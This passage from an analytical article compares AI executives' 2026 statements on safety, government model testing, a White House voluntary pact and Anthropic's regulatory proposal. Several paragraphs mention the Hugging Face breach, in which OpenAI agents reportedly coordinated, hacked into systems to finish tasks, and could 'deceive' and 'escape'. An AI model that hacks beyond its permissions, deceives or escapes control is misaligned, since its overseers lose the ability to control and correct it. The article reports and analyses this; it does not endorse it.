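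The Hugging Face breach followed in July, according to Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack*. It did not come up in Boorstin's interview. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" in late August, according to Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI*. In September, Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives.

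On 11 September, Altman told *Fortune* that the laboratories would soon announce a collaboration on safety. By 14 September, he had also agreed to outside monitoring and supported slowing the deployment of models when safety required it, according to IT之家's *微软CEO纳德拉发布警告：AI必须处于人类控制之下* (2026). In July, he had talked about getting through government testing more smoothly. His new position left open who would decide when safety required a delay.

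The breach explains this better than a change of audience does, because *Fortune* is a business magazine whose readers overlap with CNBC's viewers. The breach involved OpenAI's own agents and loss of control, one of the dangers Altman had named in June. The resignation and Amodei's plan for a slowdown also made it harder for the head of a rival company to say that people were talking too much about the negatives.

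### Nadella on bugs

Nadella addressed several audiences within a few days that September. On 13 September, the day after Amodei published his plan, he said that superintelligence must remain under human control (Compton, 2026, *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'*). He said that AI that failed to meet this condition was not worth pursuing, and he backed "deliberate pacing", according to Free Press Journal's *If The AI We Build Is Not Helping Humanity*.

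The next evening he told Microsoft's staff in a memo that as the risks rose, companies should take as much time as they needed. Otherwise, he wrote, they would lose their licence to operate. IT之家 reports that he also welcomed more testing by outsiders.

He was calmer on *All-In*, a podcast hosted by technology investors, in an episode dated 15 September. When the hosts asked whether AI labs needed to slow down, he repeated that AI must stay under human control, but said the most important thing about pace was to spread the technology widely. He treated agents that hack into systems to finish a task as a software defect. According to 林 (2026), in *微软CEO纳德拉：企业必须掌握AI主权，避免过度依赖单一大模型*, he thought AI labs should stop and fix such defects, as database makers do when a bug destroys data.

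Nadella's rule has a clearer trigger than Suleyman's pledge because a company stops when it sees a serious failure. But the rule takes effect only after something has gone wrong, whereas the pledge requires proof beforehand. Database engineers can usually trace a fault and restore lost data from a backup. Nadella conceded on the podcast that people do not yet fully understand how to build intelligence, so AI developers may not be able to find the fault, and they may not get the chance to repair a system that has escaped their control.

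Nadella also warned against treating AI as human or mysterious. A day later Suleyman, in an essay that criticised Anthropic for making Claude seem human, wrote that the agents in the Hugging Face incident could "coordinate, deceive, escape, and self-sacrifice". The two men run the same company's AI effort, but Nadella had described a bug, while Suleyman's account was closer to a deliberate escape. Nadella's own message varied much less between audiences. He told both his staff and the investors' podcast that people must stay in control and that outsiders should test the models, though he made the comparison with a database only on the podcast.

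## Regulation and government testing of models

All five executives have spoken in favour of outside testing or regulation of AI, but they differ over whether a company should be free to refuse it. The question became practical in June 2026, when the US government asked OpenAI to hold back a finished model.

### How the government tested GPT-5.6

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to set up a voluntary programme for testing new models before release. About three weeks later, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Axios' source said the offices asked because GPT-5.6 had abilities like those of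 Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit flaws in widely used software.

OpenAI announced the limited release on 26 June in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), adding that it believed in broad access. Sol, the most capable version, had not crossed OpenAI's "Cyber Critical" threshold. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, it found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one, according to Fortune (2026). The government still wanted the release restricted.

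The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, ran the tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. General release followed on 9 July, the day Boorstin interviewed Altman. She asked whether OpenAI had made changes because of the tests. "Yes, of course," he told CNBC, adding that when the testers found something, OpenAI either fixed it or argued that the model was behaving well. He said there had been "many changes" but described none, so viewers couldn't tell whether the tests had caught serious dangers or small faults.

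It is also unclear how voluntary the process was. A White House official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted", and pointed out that the June order rules out mandatory licensing. But Tom's Hardware reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had called Altman to warn him against releasing the model without approval. By the official's account OpenAI could have refused to wait, but earlier that month Altman had seen Lutnick's department bar foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which in effect forced Anthropic to withdraw them.

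Altman was less enthusiastic in private. In a June memo to employees, he wrote that the limited release was "not our preferred long term model". Two weeks later on CNBC, he called the process "very productive" and praised the government's technical ability. He had good reason to be polite, because the same officials would test his next model. He had also got roughly what he wanted, since the wider release came a couple of weeks after the memo, as he had hoped.

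### Altman's comparison with air travel

Boorstin then asked Altman about his proposal for a US-led standards body for AI. Altman said people should be able to use AI with the same confidence as air passengers, who don't want to wonder whether the plane will crash or whether someone has done the safety work. He hoped that regulation would be global, quick, fair and "light", and that it would not get in the way of smaller companies.

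Passengers have that confidence partly because aviation rules are strict. In the United States, an airline can't carry passengers in a new type of airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified the design against published standards, and the agency can ground the aircraft later. Testing of AI models involved neither certification against published standards nor a power to withdraw a model later. In August, Forlini (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish its testing framework and would share it only with companies that might take part. Altman wanted the public to trust AI as it trusts airlines, but he did not ask for the legal powers that help produce that trust.

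It is also hard to make regulation both "global" and "light." The International Atomic Energy Agency, which he had offered as a model on CNBC in June, sends inspectors into nuclear plants under binding agreements. He may have meant strict rules for a few extreme dangers and light ones for everything else, which is close to what he said in October.

In August, OpenAI asked for binding law, which Altman had not done on CNBC. It backed a California law that requires AI companies to publish a safety framework and a plan for reducing catastrophic risks, and to report any loss of control of a model. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman says the world must accept AI's 'bad things'*, OpenAI also asked the state to require monitoring of models during development. But OpenAI had suffered the Hugging Face breach between the CNBC interview and these requests, and a duty to report and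 monitor still doesn't let a government stop a release.

In September, Altman backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, according to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. The headline of Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Sam Altman 'Confident' Industry Can Police AI Safety* (2026) indicates that he still trusted the companies to do much of the work. On 28 September, OpenAI halted the release of a new model over worries about its safety. Altman returned to CNBC the next day and said that the company was pacing itself and that this "includes sometimes not training a model".

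On CNBC in July, he said companies needed to be confident in their safety claims because otherwise "the world is going to get uncomfortable very fast". He gave a similar reason there in September, saying he wanted strong safety cases so that people "don't have a bunch of anxiety". This is a natural way to explain safety to customers and shareholders, but a company could also reduce anxiety by reassuring people about an unsafe model.

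In October, a host of Politico's *Decoded* podcast asked Altman how OpenAI's view of new rules differed from Anthropic's. He replied that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. He said he would not give up those benefits for a guarantee of no scams, misuse or major hacks, but he made an exception for catastrophic risks. In July, he had said he hoped people could use AI "without having to think about safety".

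*Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman also rejected the view that AI is so dangerous that a single lab should hold it and share out the gains. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company's proposed rules cover only the most advanced systems. The reply is fair because Anthropic's published proposal doesn't call for a single lab to hold AI or try to prevent every scam. OpenAI and Anthropic both want to prevent catastrophes. Their larger disagreement is over how much power a government should have to stop a release.

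### Amodei's proposal and who heard it

Amodei had used the aviation comparison a month before Altman, to argue for much stricter rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published on 10 June 2026, he wrote that governments should require outside testing of advanced models and be able to block or reverse their release. The tests would cover four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI that automates AI research and so makes the other three worse. A government agency could run the tests, or the government could license and inspect private organisations to run them.

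He would limit the blocking power to those four dangers and add protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The Commerce Department's treatment of Mythos and Fable that month shows why an AI company might want such limits.

Anthropic's accompanying proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) if their developers have more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide annual revenue and rise with repeated violations. At least one independent evaluator would have to publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports. Anthropic also asked Congress not to override state AI laws unless it passed a federal law at least as strong as this proposal.

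Amodei had previously asked for less regulation. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew which dangers would appear first or how to test for them, so detailed rules might have produced paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws that make companies disclose their safety practices. Amodei thinks Mythos ended that uncertainty for cyberattacks. His case is weaker for the other dangers on his list, since he says only that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from AI acting on its own may not be far behind.

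The day after the essay appeared, ABC News published an interview in which Dario Amodei asked for the government to have the power to block unsafe technology "in a narrow way". *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for stronger regulation of AI* (Leath, 2026) also reports the ways he suggested to fund support for displaced workers, including a higher capital gains tax and taxes on AI companies. A general audience therefore heard his central demand, along with some proposals that investors might not like.

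Bloomberg's viewers probably heard less. *The Circuit* came out on the same day as the essay, so Chang must have recorded it beforehand. In the extended cut that Bloomberg Originals released a week later, Amodei described a way to raise standards without a law. Trustworthy companies would agree to do the right thing, and the others would have to follow or look bad. The published summaries of both versions mention his call for checks and balances, but not mandatory testing or a power to block models. The extended cut has a chapter on government checks and balances, starting 55 minutes in, but the shorter version's chapter list has no chapter on government.

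*Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models* (2026), a report in the Miami Herald's business section, covered both the mandatory tests and the blocking power that Amodei proposed. An investor who relied on the Bloomberg profile, however, could easily have missed that he wanted the government to be able to stop Anthropic from selling a new model.

### Chip exports to China

On Bloomberg, Amodei asked for one binding rule, the US restrictions on selling the most advanced AI chips to China. He told Chang that he supported such controls even though some chipmakers disagreed. Chang had just named Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, among his biggest backers. "I'm saying it again now, even after we've signed more partnerships," he said.

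The essay gives his reasons. He expects AI to become the main source of military and economic power, and thinks a country three years behind could be as outmatched as medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. He credits the controls with much of America's lead and wants to tighten them, extend them to more chipmaking equipment and coordinate them with allies.

The policy also suits Anthropic, because it leaves Chinese competitors with less computing power. But he told Chang that cutting off access to Anthropic's models in China had cost the company several hundred million dollars, a significant fraction of its revenue at the time.

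Altman sounded much more relaxed on CNBC. Asked in July about reports that Chinese models were catching up, he said the open-source ones were getting very good and added, "I think that's fine." He was discussing models rather than chip sales, so he did not directly contradict Amodei. They do differ on international cooperation. Altman wants countries with different political systems to work together on the gravest risks now, while Amodei would begin with a coalition of democracies that shares chips among its members and denies them to adversaries. Other countries could join once they met the coalition's standards.

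That approach could make a pause in AI development harder to arrange. Amodei told ABC that a pause would work only if all the relevant players, including geopolitical adversaries, agreed to it and others could verify their compliance. Those players would have to include China, which he said he didn't trust at all. He hopes that the benefits of joining the coalition and the disadvantages of staying outside will eventually bring other countries in. China might instead work harder to make its own chips.

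### Suleyman, Hassabis and Nadella

The other three have been less specific. On Bloomberg in December 2025, Suleyman proposed audits and more contact with governments, but by September 2026 he had not settled who should do the judging. In May 2026, Microsoft and Google DeepMind agreed to let CAISI evaluate new models before release. Microsoft also took part in the White House's August review of its testing framework. Both steps went further than Suleyman's proposal because they involved a named government body, though neither required Microsoft to obey it.

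At Stanford in June, Hassabis called for "smart regulation" that was "fleet-footed" enough to keep up with the technology, according to McDowell. He worried about a "race to the bottom", in which laboratories cut corners on safety because their rivals do. Rules binding on every laboratory would address this better than voluntary ones, which put the companies that follow them at a disadvantage. But Altman and Amodei could both accept the phrase "smart regulation" and still disagree about whether a regulator should be able to stop a release.

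Nadella made his September case for outside testing in the memo to Microsoft's staff and on *All-In*, not on CNBC or Bloomberg.

### The White House pact

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The six were Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is part of SpaceX. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) does not list Microsoft as a signatory.

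The companies promised to set up strong internal controls, hire an independent outside auditor to check whether they work, and form a board committee to examine the auditor's reports. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the controls should monitor what models can do and whether their aims match people's, and stop the models from hacking into other systems. According to the accord, it "may make sense" to make these steps law over time.

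The following table compares the pact with the federal testing programme and Anthropic's proposal.

| | Federal testing, from June 2026 | White House pact, September 2026 | Anthropic's proposal, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | CAISI | Company staff and an outside auditor | Independent evaluators |
| Who receives the findings | Officials and the company | A committee of the company's board | The public, through a published review |
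| Power to stop a release | None, according to the White House | None announced | Yes, for four kinds of danger |
| Legal force | Voluntary | Voluntary | Law, with fines |

*Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called the pact "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other". He said he would appoint someone to oversee it, and earlier that day he had promised never to stifle the technology's growth. Amodei told reporters that AI had "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion". The agreement he signed was much weaker than the law he had asked for in June, though signing didn't stop him from continuing to ask for it.

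Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already doing some of what they promised. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told them he was sceptical of putting so much faith in self-policing. His view gained some support the same day, when *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face breach, and that executives had pushed for faster testing. An outside auditor might have caught these problems, but under the pact the auditor's report would go to a committee of the company's own board.

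The pact also leaves a legal problem unsolved, because rival companies that agree to slow down may break competition law. Amodei had written two weeks earlier that some useful forms of coordination would "require government support" (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). The steps the companies announced don't provide that support, because they concern audits, not the pace of development.

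### Whether regulation protects large companies

When Amodei published his June proposal, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Economists use the term regulatory capture when an industry gains influence over its regulator and turns the rules to its advantage. Large companies can do this without breaking any rules. Testing and legal advice cost a company with billions in revenue a much smaller share of its income than they cost a small competitor. A large company can also afford to help write the rules, which may then resemble what it already does.

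Amodei replied in a long post on X on 15 August. He said Anthropic had supported policies that slow down the leading developers and give smaller rivals an advantage. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate power, but blamed the technology itself, because models improve as developers spend more on building them. He thought that releasing a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that anyone can run it helps a little, but mainly shifts power to whoever owns the most chips. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports his argument that good rules could reduce AI's dangers, restrain the leading companies and still leave room for open models.

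Anthropic's thresholds address the concern about small start-ups well, since a company with $50 million in revenue and a modest research budget would face none of the proposed duties. But according to Lawfare, start-ups dispute that the revenue exemptions in existing state laws spare them the cost of compliance. For example, a large customer might demand the same safety documents from every supplier, even those the law exempts.

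The thresholds help a serious challenger less. A new company trying to catch up with Anthropic would probably have to spend more than $1 billion on research, so it could come under the rules before it had much revenue. A delay of a few weeks would also hurt it more than it would hurt a company that already had popular models on sale. Legislators could reduce the problem by setting deadlines for testers or paying for the first tests. The quick rules Altman requested would also help.

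Amodei also supported a body like FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, and FINRA can fine or expel them, so it has much more force than the September pact. But its members pay for it, and if the largest AI companies funded their own regulator, they would have another way to influence it.
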